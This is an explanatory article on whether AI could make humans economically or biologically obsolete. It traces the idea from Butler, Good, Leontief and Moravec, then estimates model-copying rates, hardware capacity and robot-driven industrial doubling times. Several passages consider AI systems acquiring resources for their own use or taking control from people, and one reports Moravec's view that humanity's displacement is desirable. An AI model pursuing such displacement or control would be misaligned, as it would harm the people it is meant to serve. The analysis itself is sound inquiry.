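# Whether AI could make humans obsolete, economically or biologically

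## What it would mean for people to become obsolete

Human obsolescence is the idea that artificial systems could replace people as workers or as the species that controls most of the earth's resources. The idea is older than the computer and rests on two separate arguments. The biological argument is that artificial systems can multiply and change far faster than people can raise children or evolve. The economic argument is that once machines do every kind of work cheaply, wages may fall below what it costs to keep a person alive.

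Both arguments usually assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can do every task people do for pay, given suitable machinery for the physical parts of jobs such as bricklaying and nursing. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane (2025), in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by Artificial Intelligence?*, define AGI more narrowly, as AI that can carry out any cognitive task a human can. A system could meet that definition and still leave much manual work to people.

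### Five claims under one word

A typewriter is obsolete because something else does its job better and hardly anyone buys one. Applied to people, the word is much less definite. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane have in mind a superintelligence, an AI far beyond the best human minds, that uses the planet's resources without regard for humanity. Scheutz (2025), in *Are AI Machines Making Humans Obsolete?*, deals with changes in the job market as well as with machines that no longer need human help to develop or operate. Brynjolfsson and McAfee (2015), in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, are concerned with economic irrelevance. At least five claims go under the one name:

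- Nobody needs human labour, because machines can do all of it.
- People still have work, but it pays less than they need to live on.
- Machines outnumber people.
- People lose control of land, energy, capital and the other resources they depend on.
- People are a worse design than machines, and machines ought to replace them.

Each of these can be true without the others. Someone who lives on dividends can be rich even if nobody would pay for their labour. The economist Wassily Leontief gave an example in a 1982 essay, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016). Fifty years earlier, a prosperous Iowa farm family had worked 75 or 80 hours a week with a team of horses, and most of its income was in effect wages. By 1982 machines did most of the work. At the going hourly rate the family's own labour was probably worth little more than before, perhaps less, but the family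 lived far better because it owned the machines. This family had kept its farm, but *Automation and Job Loss* points out that farming employed 25 to 30% of American workers in the 1930s and only 2 to 3% in 1982, so something like nine in ten of the family's neighbours had gone.

People who have never bought shares can also receive income without working. Alaska pays each eligible resident a dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. In 2014, as Brynjolfsson and McAfee note, the payment was $1,884, which is far too little to live on.

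A machine's ability to do a job does not determine what the job pays. If machines that can do the job are scarce and more profitable elsewhere, employers will keep hiring people for it. Wages can also fall below subsistence for reasons unrelated to machines, such as a failed harvest. Economic obsolescence should therefore mean that human labour no longer earns enough to live on because machines do the same work for less.

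A group's size also says little about how much it controls. Chickens outnumber people and control nothing, while a few thousand colonial officials have governed many millions. AI systems are also hard to count. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, remarked that if intelligent machines communicated closely enough, it would be a matter of definition whether there was one machine or several. A count of AI systems is therefore a poor guide to their power, and the resources they direct would be a better one. Biological obsolescence covers any loss of numbers, resources or control to artificial systems that multiply and improve faster than people do, but evidence for one of these losses is not by itself evidence for the others.

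The claim that machines ought to replace people is a value judgement, so no growth rate or wage could establish it. Machines could also surpass people while people remained in charge. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes a 1951 passage in which Alan Turing considered this case. He said that even if people could keep thinking machines subservient, for instance by switching off the power at the right moments, the species should feel "greatly humbled".

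### From Butler to Moravec

The biological argument goes back at least to 13 June 1863, when the Christchurch newspaper The Press printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, an Englishman living in New Zealand, under the name "Cellarius". *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about evolving machines, reports that Butler obtained a copy of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* shortly after he arrived. Butler observed that machines were advancing at "gigantic strides" while animals and plants changed slowly. He argued that because people build and keep the machines that serve them, usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for living things. Since people were also giving machines increasing power to regulate themselves, he concluded that "we are ourselves creating our own successors".

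Butler saw a weakness in this, which was that machines could not reproduce without people to build, feed and repair them. He conceded that machinery already helped to make machinery, and that people had every interest in taking this further, but he thought full mechanical reproduction very remote. In the meantime he expected people to become to machines what horses and dogs are to people, well fed and probably better off than before. People would lose control without becoming poorer or fewer. He thought the machines would have a better character than ours, free of jealousy and greed, but he still demanded that every one of them be destroyed. The letter is partly a joke, since it regrets that courtship between steam engines still seems far off, and its only evidence is a comparison of speeds. Butler later used the piece in his 1872 novel *Erewhon*, according to Osborne's *In New Zealand, the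 young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*.

Butler lacked a reason for machines to go on improving without human inventors, and the statistician I. J. Good supplied one a century later. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design better ones again, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

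Good infers self-improvement from his definition of ultraintelligence and a premise about design. El Louadi and Ben Romdhane instead include the capacity for self-improvement in their definition, so it remains to be shown that an ultraintelligent machine is possible at all. Neither version specifies how fast the improvement would happen. A machine may design a better successor and still need years of experiments and a new factory to build it.

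Good also answered an objection from B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good agreed that a machine with only human-level intelligence would be uneconomical, but thought it "fairly probable" that twice the money would buy ultraintelligence. He offered no calculation for the factor of two. Bowden compared the cost of one machine with the cost of one child and left out additional machines, which may cost very little once the first exists.

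Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. It mentions that the human race might become "redundant" only as an opposite possibility, not as a prediction. In the 1962 essay, Good had guessed that such machines would arrive in 1978, but they did not. That essay already touches on the economic argument, since Good expected the main machines to design low-grade robots whose efficiency would cause unemployment, and hoped that the machines would suggest remedies.

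Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 1973, gave the economic argument its best-known form by comparing workers with horses. A forum post, *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, dates the comparison to 1966. It was certainly in print by 1979, in his *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, and he developed it in a 1983 chapter for the National Academy of Engineering, which the website Fabius Maximus (2015) reproduces. He wrote there that a machine can in principle replace any worker who follows specific instructions, and that the role of human labour was bound to shrink as that of farm horses had when tractors came.

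In Leontief's comparison, a farmer could delay buying a tractor by feeding his horses fewer oats, and workers can delay their replacement by accepting lower wages. But tractors keep improving, while a horse needs a minimum amount of food, and Leontief added that the limits on cutting human wages are narrow. Eventually a machine can do the work for less than a worker needs to live on. Most later versions of the economic argument have the same structure, though Leontief himself did not extend his to AGI. In the text that Fabius Maximus reproduces, he makes an exception for creative imagination, which he thought machines could not replace.

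Leontief's forecast of rising unemployment did badly. The American rate was above 10% from September 1982 to June 1983, and Conversable Economist lists several later periods when it was 5.5% or lower. Wage inequality did widen, as he feared. The unemployment record counts against his timing, but it is much weaker evidence about what would happen if machines could do everything, because the computers of those decades left most tasks to people.

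Leontief did not think that people must share the fate of horses. "Human beings are not horses," he wrote in 1979, because they can reason and vote. He wanted shorter working hours and income from outside the labour market. Brynjolfsson and McAfee add that people can own capital and revolt. But owning capital protects only those who have it, and the same article cites an estimate that the richest 1% held 48% of the world's wealth in 2014. Votes and revolts also depend on people keeping political power, so this defence against poverty assumes that they have not already lost control.

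In *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1988) returned to the biological argument and filled the gap that Butler had left. He expected machines to match human abilities within forty years. He argued that people already store culture outside their genes, in libraries and computers, and that machines do more to maintain it every year. Sooner or later, he wrote, machines will know enough to handle "their own maintenance, reproduction, and self-improvement without help". Culture could then pass from one generation of machines to the next without biological humans, which he called a genetic takeover.

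Moravec held that the displacement of humanity in its present form was desirable as well as inevitable, according to a summary of *Superhumanism*, Platt's (1995) profile of him. His forecast doesn't support his approval, since a reader could accept every step of the argument about machine reproduction and still regard the outcome as a catastrophe, much as Butler professed to.

### Doubling time, marginal product and labour share

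The biological argument depends on rates of growth, and the simplest way to state one is a doubling time: the time that a population, a stock or a capability takes to double. If N₀ is the starting number and T the doubling time, the number after time t is

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T).

If a thousand robots double in number every year, there will be about a million after ten years and 8.4 billion, roughly the present human population, after 23 years. A thousand people whose number grows by 1% a year take about 70 years to double, and number about 1,100 after ten years. These figures assume that the doubling time stays constant, but it lengthens when materials, energy or space run short.

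The economic argument depends on the marginal product of labour, the extra output from one more unit of labour. Suppose four bakers make 400 loaves a day and a fifth brings the total to 460. The fifth baker's marginal product is 60 loaves. If each loaf sells for £1 more than its flour and fuel cost, the bakery gains by hiring that baker at any wage below £60 a day. In a competitive market, rival bakeries bid the wage up towards £60.

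Now suppose a machine adds the same 60 loaves for £15 a day, and bakeries can get as many of these machines as they want. No bakery will pay a person more than £15 a day for the work. If food and shelter cost £20 a day, a baker can no longer live on that wage. Cheaper bread also lowers the cost of living, so a full wage model has to include both the lower wage and the lower living costs, along with what the baker could earn elsewhere.

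Labour share is the fraction of national income paid for work. If national income is 100 and wages make up 60 of it, the labour share is 60%. If machines then raise national income to 1,000 and total wages rise to 100, the labour share drops to 10%, yet the same number of workers earn two-thirds more than before. A falling labour share shows only that other incomes have grown faster than wages, although people often take it as a sign that workers are getting poorer. It does indicate a shift of income, and probably of influence, towards those who own the machines.

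### The steps of each argument

Written out, the biological argument has four steps, and a failure at any of them stops it or slows it down.

| Biological argument | Section that tests the step |
|---|---|
| A computer can copy a trained AI program far faster than parents can raise a child. | How long it takes to raise a person and to copy a program |
| Factories and robots can multiply the chips, power plants and machine bodies that the copies need, with less and less human help. | How fast machines could build more machines |
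| Engineers, or the machines themselves, can improve AI systems faster than human bodies and brains change. | How fast bodies, brains and AI systems are redesigned |
| Systems that multiply and improve faster take numbers, resources or control from people. | Whether faster copying would displace people |

The argument depends most on its last step. Fast copying would produce many machines, but machines that people own and direct add to those people's resources. People would be displaced only if something else also happened, such as machines acquiring resources for their own use, or owners no longer having any reason to share with everyone else.

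The economic argument applies equally to obedient machines that their owners hire out at a profit, so it doesn't depend on machines being hostile or independent.

| Economic argument | Section that tests the step |
|---|---|
| Machines can do every task that people do for pay, and buyers do not pay extra for a human being. | Which work might remain with people |
| Owners can keep adding machines until the machine's price for a task is below what a person needs to live on. | What human labour would earn if machines could do all of it |
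| Competition holds the human wage down to that price. | What human labour would earn if machines could do all of it |
| People who lose one kind of work find no other that pays a living wage. | What happened when human occupations were automated |

These steps lead to low wages, but not necessarily to poverty. People become poor only if they also own too little and receive too little from others, which depends more on property and politics than on technology. Horses had neither property nor votes, so their disappearance from farms and streets (Why working horses disappeared) is evidence of how machines replace labour, but does not establish what happens to displaced workers who have both.

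## How long it takes to raise a person and to copy a program

Parents need about two decades to raise a child to working age, while a computer can copy a large AI model in a few minutes. But the copy is a file that does no work until somebody finds chips to run it on. The biological argument depends on working copies multiplying quickly, and the available hardware limits how fast they can multiply.

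### Raising a skilled worker

A pregnancy lasts nine months. In most rich countries, children spend twelve or thirteen years in school, and university graduates start work at about 22. American surgeons finish training in their thirties. The US Department of Agriculture estimated that a middle-income married couple would spend $233,610 on a child born in 2015 through age 17, excluding university fees. American public schools spend more than $15,000 a year on each pupil, which adds about $200,000 over thirteen years. Each new child has to be raised and taught almost entirely from the start, even if a parent is a surgeon.

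A hospital can hire a surgeon in a few weeks, but another hospital then has one fewer. The world's supply of surgeons grows only as fast as new surgeons finish training.

For a whole population, the pace depends on generation time, the average age at which parents have their children. Wang, Al-Saffar and colleagues (2023), in *Human generation times across the past 250,000 years*, estimated it from whole genomes, using the fact that the mix of new mutations parents pass on changes with their age. The average over that period was 26.9 years, with fathers at 30.7 and mothers at 23.2. If G is the generation time and each generation is R times as large as the one before, the population doubles in

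T = G × ln 2 / ln R.

If every couple raised six children, and all of those children went on to do the same, R would be 3 and the population would double about every 17 years. The world's fastest growth on record, according to United Nations estimates, was a little over 2% a year in the 1960s, enough to double the population in 30 years or slightly more. Growth has since fallen below 1%. Women now have about 2.25 children on average, slightly more than the roughly 2.1 that would keep the population steady in the long run, and the UN expects the world's population to peak in the 2080s.

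### Copying a trained model

A developer trains a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, over months of calculation on many thousands of chips. The weights then stay fixed, so anyone who copies them gets everything the training produced. Making another copy requires only a file transfer, whereas a second surgeon costs about as much to train as the first.

A model with 10¹² weights, each stored in two bytes, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16,000 gigabits. A link that carries 100 gigabits a second, an ordinary speed inside a data centre, can copy it to another machine in 160 seconds. If every machine that has the file keeps sending it to new machines, the number of copies doubles every 160 seconds. Given enough disks to store them, there would be a million copies after 53 minutes and more copies than living people after 88 minutes.

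Running the model takes far more hardware than storing it. A computer has to load the weights into the memory of specialised chips and then calculate each token, a word or piece of a word, one after another. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, estimates the computation needed for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights. Storing each weight in half a byte shrinks the file to 500 gigabytes. The model uses 32 billion of its weights for each token, with one multiplication and one addition per weight, so a token takes about 64 billion operations. At 35 tokens a second, which Epoch AI treats as the slowest speed users find acceptable, one copy needs about 2.2 trillion operations a second just to write.

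However, the copies can share a file, because one set of weights loaded into a rack of 72 Nvidia chips can serve many users at once. In Epoch AI's idealised calculation, the rack's total output keeps rising until it handles about 870 requests together. Each stream of work needs extra memory for the text it is processing. This is about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens, and so about 4.5 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens, which coding sessions easily reach. When people speak of a million copies of a model at work, they mean a million of these streams, which may share a few thousand sets of weights.

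Kimi K2.6 costs $4 per million tokens of output, so an hour of continuous writing at 35 tokens a second costs about 50 cents. That excludes the charge for reading, and AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, read much more than they write. Epoch AI cites reports that Apple lets some software engineers use up to $300 of tokens a day, which is more than many people earn in a day. Carl Shulman, who studies the long-run effects of AI, said in *Carl Shulman on Dwarkesh Podcast June 2023* (2023) that anyone who has the software can copy it freely, but the amount of hardware depends on how much people spend on it.

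### How many copies the hardware could run

The best-known estimate of the number of copies comes from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In *AI could defeat all of us combined* he took figures from a report by his colleague Ajeya Cotra on when AI might transform the economy. He assumed an AI that can do anything a person can do when working remotely from a computer. Training such a system takes far more compute, or calculation, than running it, so a company that has just trained one has the means to run a great many. If C is the number of operations used in training and r the number of operations per second that one copy needs, the same compute will run

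copies = C / (r × t)

for a time t. Karnofsky's answer was several hundred million copies for about a year each, over a thousand times the combined workforce of a company the size of Intel or Google. Round figures of 10³⁰ operations for training and 10¹⁴ a second for running give about that number.

Epoch AI estimates that the largest training run it lists, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, though newer models may well have taken more. That much computation could run about 7 million copies of Kimi K2.6 for a year, counting only the computation used to write output. Epoch AI assumes that a typical coding request has 25 tokens of input for each token of output. If the model has to process all of that input afresh, the number of copies falls to about 270,000.

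| Figures used | Operations in training | Operations per second per copy | Copies for one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round figures that match Karnofsky's result | 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 320 million |
| Grok 4's training, Kimi K2.6's writing | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.2 × 10¹² | 7 million |
| The same, with 25 tokens read for each one written | 5 × 10²⁶ | 5.8 × 10¹³ | 270,000 |

The new figures are between 45 and 1,200 times lower than Karnofsky's, because Grok 4's training took 2,000 times less compute than he assumes a human-level system would need. They are also rough, because they combine one company's training run with another company's model. Grok 4 is probably more expensive to run than that model, but a developer can avoid much of the repeated work by storing the results of reading a text.

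The formula also doesn't establish that anyone would have the chips. A company that owns the machines it trained on can use them to run copies the day after training ends, but if it rented them, it has to find the money to rent them again. The number of copies running at once also depends on how long the owner wants them, since 7 million copies for a year take the same compute as 28 million for three months.

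Counting the world's chips directly avoids some of these problems. Epoch AI estimates that the two main types of Nvidia's Blackwell chip, as installed or sold by the end of 2025, could together run Kimi K2.6 at between 500 million tokens a second for long texts and 20 billion for short ones. That is enough for 14 million to 570 million streams at 35 tokens a second each. Epoch AI's research summary, *Economic impact of AI*, gives a later estimate by Jason Li that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, the most capable ones, or billions on efficient open models.

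None of these are counts of human-equivalent workers. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* puts that number at about 7 million (90% interval: 400,000 to around 300 million) for the tasks that AI could already do. It adds that AI can't fully substitute for people, so this doesn't mean that OpenAI could fill 7 million jobs. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects that the resources used to train a future, much more capable model could run millions of instances of it, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed. His number of instances is well within the range of the hardware estimates, but a count of chips can't show whether each instance would be as capable as he assumes.

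### How fast the hardware grows

By January 2026, the world's AI chips had the computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, a standard model from the previous generation, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The chips needed over 10 gigawatts of electricity, about twice as much as New York City uses.

In the most recent comparison in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, doubling in just under nine months, about the length of a pregnancy. Capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold, doubling in five and a half months. Agents depend heavily on memory as well as arithmetic, so counting arithmetic alone would have missed almost half of the growth.

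Human population growth should be compared with these rates, not with the 160 seconds of the file transfer. They are still about forty times faster than the fastest doubling of the world's population, and if capacity kept growing 2.6-fold each year, it would be 14,000 times larger after ten years. There is some reason to doubt that it will, because Epoch AI reports that new capacity sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Any further growth needs more chip factories and power plants (How fast machines could build more machines).

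The chip shortage already affects users. According to Epoch AI's rough indicators, demand for tokens has been growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to supply them from a model of fixed size has grown 3.4-fold. Anthropic has cut customers' quotas at peak hours. It could copy Claude's weights in minutes, but it would still need more chips to serve more customers.

### Digital minds that reproduce

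In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) observe that software is quick and easy to copy exactly, "provided computer hardware is available". They also assume that people can build hardware rapidly as long as its output pays for its manufacture. If a digital mind earns more than its chips cost, its owner has a reason to buy more chips and run more minds, whose earnings pay for further chips. Population changes that would take humans centuries could then happen in a fraction of one lifetime, until some other limit stopped them.

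They also argue that an owner who deletes a digital mind can immediately replace it with a fully trained copy of the newest edition, whereas human parents wait nine months for "a drooling baby". Competition would push owners to make such replacements often, so a population of digital minds could be entirely replaced without growing.

Shulman and Bostrom focus mainly on minds that can feel and want things, because they ask what such minds would be owed. The argument about reproduction applies equally to minds without feelings. But it assumes that each new copy earns at least as much as its hardware costs, and growth stops when that is no longer true.

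The economist Robin Hanson studied a different kind of copy in *The Age of Em* (2016). An em, short for emulation, is a computer model of a particular person's brain, made from a detailed scan. Nobody can make one yet. An em of a surgeon would start with everything the surgeon had gained from upbringing and training, so the twenty or thirty years it takes to raise one skilled person would be enough for any number of copies. Hanson therefore expects most ems to be copies of a small number of unusually productive people. The section "What human labour would earn if machines could do all of it" covers how he thinks this would affect wages.

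Much of Hanson's book concerns uses of copying that have no parallel among people. Karnofsky's *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* draws on several of them. An em could make hundreds of copies of itself to try different ways of learning a skill, then make many copies of the one that did best. A temporary copy could finish a job and then retire to a life at very slow speed, which needs little hardware. Karnofsky finds much of the book too specific and doesn't expect a real world of digital people to have much in common with it.

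All of this assumes that a digital mind is cheap to keep. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Shulman and Bostrom give almost no evidence for that beyond the falling price of computers. Present hardware allows a rough check. A Blackwell rack draws about 130 kilowatts, so on Epoch AI's figures each stream of Kimi K2.6 uses between 11 watts for short texts and 440 watts for very long ones. A human body runs on about 100 watts of food. People also need heating, transport and much else, so the comparison probably favours the machine, but by less than Shulman and Bostrom imply when they write of costs "far below" ours. A stream of Kimi K2.6 is also not the equal of a human mind, so the cost of running a digital mind that matches one remains unknown.

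### A million copies of the same mind

A million copies of one model have the same weights, so they tend to make the same mistakes, unlike a million people with different upbringings. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, said in an interview with Rodriguez that if a handful of companies each run a million copies of their one to three smartest systems, basically ten minds will decide almost everything. He was worried about the values of those minds, but the same reasoning applies to their errors.

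Statistics offers a way to measure the loss. Suppose n advisers each estimate some quantity, with errors of similar size, and the correlation between any two advisers' errors is ρ. Their average is as reliable as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

advisers whose errors are independent. With a correlation of only 0.1, a million copies are worth ten independent advisers, and a billion copies are worth ten as well. People have correlated errors too, because they read the same textbooks and newspapers, but they at least differ in what they have forgotten.

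Correlated errors are a serious objection to treating a million copies as a million experts on a hard question. The objection is much weaker where someone can check the answer. Hundreds of copies can try different approaches to a programming problem, and only one needs to write a program that passes the tests. The objection is weakest for routine work, because a million copies can each answer a different customer however correlated their errors are.

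Because copies of a model share the same weights, a fault can appear in all of them on the same day, whereas one surgeon's bad habit harms only that surgeon's patients. The developer can also correct all the copies at once, which no medical school can do for surgeons.

### Work that cannot be divided

Extra workers help only if there is something for them to do at the same time as the others. If a fraction s of a job has to happen in sequence and n workers can share the rest equally, the job takes

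s + (1 − s)/n

of the time that one worker would need. Suppose a project takes one worker 100 days, and ten of those days consist of steps that each depend on the one before. A hundred copies finish in just under 11 days. A million copies still need ten.

Phil Trammell applies this kind of limit to research in Epoch AI's *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*. Adding researchers speeds up research only as far as they can divide the work into different useful tasks, do these at the same time and combine the results. The standard models of automated research assume instead that each doubling of the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell finds that implausible for the numbers that copying would produce. He still thinks that automating research will probably lead to an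 explosion in technology, and his objection concerns how far and how fast it would go.

Running copies faster is one way around this limit, because it also shortens steps that must be done in sequence. Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to think at least thousands of times faster than people, partly because computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire. Clock speed is a poor guide to the speed of today's models, which need billions of operations for every word. At 35 tokens a second, Kimi K2.6 writes about ten times as fast as people speak, which is at the bottom of Amodei's range. Higher speed also uses hardware that could have run other copies. Hanson, whom Shulman and Bostrom cite on this, expects that doubling a mind's speed would take nearly twice the hardware. Amodei also acknowledges that faster thinking can't speed up a cell culture that takes a week to grow.

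The ceiling matters much less for ordinary employment than for research. More than three billion people already work in parallel, most of them at jobs they can do without waiting for one another's results. A firm could use copies to do its bookkeeping or answer its telephones without dividing the work any further than people already have.

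## How fast machines could build more machines

Each working copy of an AI model needs chips, and making chips takes factories, power plants and mines. People currently build and run all of these. The biological argument depends on machines being able to do this work with less and less human help. For that to happen quickly, machines would have to be able to copy themselves completely, and a whole industrial economy would have to be able to copy itself within a few years.

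### Von Neumann's constructor

It might seem that a machine can only make things simpler than itself, since it has to hold the instructions for the product as well as the tools to build it. In lectures in the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann showed that this is wrong. His design, which Arthur Burks published after von Neumann's death in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), has four parts:

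- a constructor, which reads the description of any machine and builds that machine from parts around it;
- a copier, which duplicates any description;
- a controller, which sets the constructor to work, then the copier, and then puts the new description into the new machine and switches it on;
- a tape with a description of the constructor, the copier and the controller.

Von Neumann's design uses the tape twice. The constructor follows it as instructions, and the copier duplicates it without interpreting it. This means the tape doesn't have to describe itself, which would require a description of the description, and so on without end. Without the copier, the machine could build another machine, but the new one would have no tape and couldn't reproduce. Living cells work in a similar way, with some enzymes copying DNA letter by letter while other machinery reads it to make proteins.

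If the tape also describes a car, the machine will make a car each time it copies itself, so a self-copying factory could make other things too. An error in the tape passes to all later copies, so such machines could evolve.

Von Neumann proved that machine self-reproduction is logically possible, not that it is fast or practical. In his first model, the machine has an unlimited supply of finished parts, such as girders and cutting tools. A real factory would have to make those parts or get them elsewhere.

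### NASA's lunar factory

In the summer of 1980, a NASA study group at the University of Santa Clara designed a factory that would make its own parts from lunar soil. NASA published the design in *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (1982). A spacecraft would land a "seed" of about 100 tonnes. Some robots would melt the ground into a level floor while others dug up soil. A chemical plant would separate the soil into useful materials, workshops would shape these into parts, and more robots would assemble them. Solar cells would supply the power.

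The group thought the seed could produce its own mass in equipment in about a year. If every copy did the same, there would be about a thousand factories after ten years. The hardest part was closure, the share of its own parts and materials that a factory can make. The designers expected that some parts, chiefly electronics, might have to come from Earth.

Even a small reliance on imports matters when growth is fast. If 5% of each factory came from Earth, the first copy would need a shipment of 5 tonnes, but the 512 factories built in the tenth year would need 2,560 tonnes in total. Nobody has built a factory that can copy itself, on the moon or anywhere else.

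### From input-output tables to a doubling time

The world economy already makes all its own machines from raw materials and lacks only a way to manufacture workers. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates how fast American industry could copy itself if machines also did the labour.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) relies mainly on an input-output table, which records what every industry buys from every other. According to the paper, the US Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years and the Bureau of Economic Analysis compiles the answers. The entry for aluminium smelting covers the electricity, ore and machining that smelters use. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry holds. The entries are in dollars, but Binder considers them detailed enough to track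 physical quantities closely. Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s and used it in 1945 to project American steel needs for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

An invented economy with two industries shows how to calculate a growth rate from such a table. A workshop builds machines, a steelworks makes steel, and both use the same kind of machine.

| | To build one machine | To make one tonne of steel |
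|---|---|---|
| Steel used up | 4 tonnes | none |
| Machine time | 6 months | 1.5 months |

Building a new machine takes six months of machine time in the steelworks, to make its four tonnes of steel, and another six in the workshop. A hundred machines, divided equally between the two, can therefore build a hundred more in a year. Suppose ten wear out that year. If every machine needs a worker and the workforce grows by 1% a year, the economy can use only 11 new machines, and the rest of its capacity can go to consumer goods. Binder explains the present economy in much the same way. People consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment, because additional factories would have nobody to staff them.

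Now suppose that a robot can do the worker's job, wears out as fast as a machine, and takes a quarter as much steel and machine time to build. The hundred machines, with a robot each, can build 80 machines and 80 robots in a year. After ten pairs have replaced the worn-out ones, 70 are left over, so the growth rate g is 0.70 a year. If new pairs start work at once and go on to build others, the doubling time is

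T = ln 2 / g = 0.693 / 0.70 ≈ 1 year.

If people take half of the surplus for their own use, g falls to 0.35 and the doubling time rises to two years.

Binder's calculation covers 398 industries, plus one that makes robots and one that runs data centres. Let x be the list of every industry's yearly output, and leave out consumption and foreign trade. All output then goes to one of three uses:

x = Ax + Dx + gKx.

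For each dollar of output, A gives the goods used up in production, D the replacements for worn-out equipment, and K the equipment and buildings an industry needs in place. The mix of industries that allows the largest g gives the economy's fastest steady growth. Von Neumann also worked out this method, so economists call the result the von Neumann growth rate.

In the fastest-growing mix, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with 1.1% in today's American economy. Construction rises from under 5% to nearly 20%. Robots make up only 1.4% and data centres 0.5%.

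Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and replaces a worker paid $30 an hour. Working around the clock, the robot would pay for itself in about six weeks. For the thinking, he assumes that a server with eight AI chips can replace more than a hundred workers and costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre.

The result also depends on how many hours factories run. The table gives doubling times in years, calculated from Binder's growth rates, for three levels of use. Each row adds a cost or delay to the one above.

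| | Present hours | Day and night, with stops for maintenance | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and data centres replace labour | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Mining and energy need twice the equipment | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| New equipment waits a month and new buildings six months before use | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

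Binder expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns, which gives a doubling time of 9 to 14 months before accounting for consumption. He considers this estimate conservative because it assumes no new technology beyond what is needed to replace people. Tables for other rich countries give similar results.

Binder's estimate for computing is less secure than his figures for steel or machinery because it relies on a guess at how much computing matches a human brain. Plausible values span a factor of 10,000. Binder writes that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips wouldn't affect growth significantly. But in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, with factories running day and night, the doubling time rises from 0.9 to 1.5 years if robots are ten times as expensive and ten times as much computing is needed. That is still very fast, though a factor of ten covers only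 part of the uncertainty about computing.

### Starting from the present economy

A doubling time of about a year applies only once the economy has the right mix of industries. In the two-industry example, suppose 80 of the hundred machines were in the steelworks and nobody could move them. The workshop could then build only 32 pairs a year instead of 80, and growth would be slow until the workshop had more machines.

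In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates how long this adjustment would take if consumption never fell below its present level. He tracks utility output because everything needs energy and power plants are slow to build. If people reinvested half of all output and new equipment took six months to come into use, utility output would double in 4.3 years and double again 2.3 years later. Machinery and metal production could double within months, since they start from a small share of output. The number of robots would pass 20 million in about the fourth year.

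These figures assume that AI can do every job from the first day and that investors respond at once. Binder acknowledges that a slow start would add time. But companies may already have built many robots and automated factories before AI can do every job, which would shorten the adjustment.

### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

The fastest forecasts also depend on the technology improving. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar describe three stages in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note they call rough.

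In the first stage, people still do the physical work, but AI systems direct them, for instance by watching through cameras and giving advice. Davidson and Hadshar guess that better workers, better-run firms and the movement of office staff into manual jobs could together raise physical output about tenfold. This is a one-time gain rather than a doubling time, because there is a limit to how efficiently people can work.

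In the second stage, robots run the factories and build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how long the first doubling would take. The first estimate uses American manufacturing, which produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of equipment and buildings. At that rate, the equipment and buildings would take about two years to produce as much value as they are worth. Davidson and Hadshar shorten this to a year or less because robots can work at night and AI could run factories better. The second estimate starts from a $100,000 robot that does $240,000 of work a year and so repays its cost in five months. Building new factories quickly would be expensive, which lengthens the estimate to between one and two years, but cheaper planning by AI shortens it again to about one year.

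The note's main text puts the first doubling at around a year, but its appendix ends with "a few years". The agreement with Binder is weaker evidence than it seems, because Davidson and Hadshar credit him and a colleague with suggesting the first method, and both calculations use American data on the value of equipment.

They expect growth to accelerate as robots become cheaper to make. Based on other industries, they estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. If it takes three doublings, and the first three take a year each, the next three would take six months each, the three after that three months each, and so on. After about six years, the doubling time would be under a week and there would be more than 250,000 times as many robots. This result depends on extending a cost trend far beyond anything industry has experienced.

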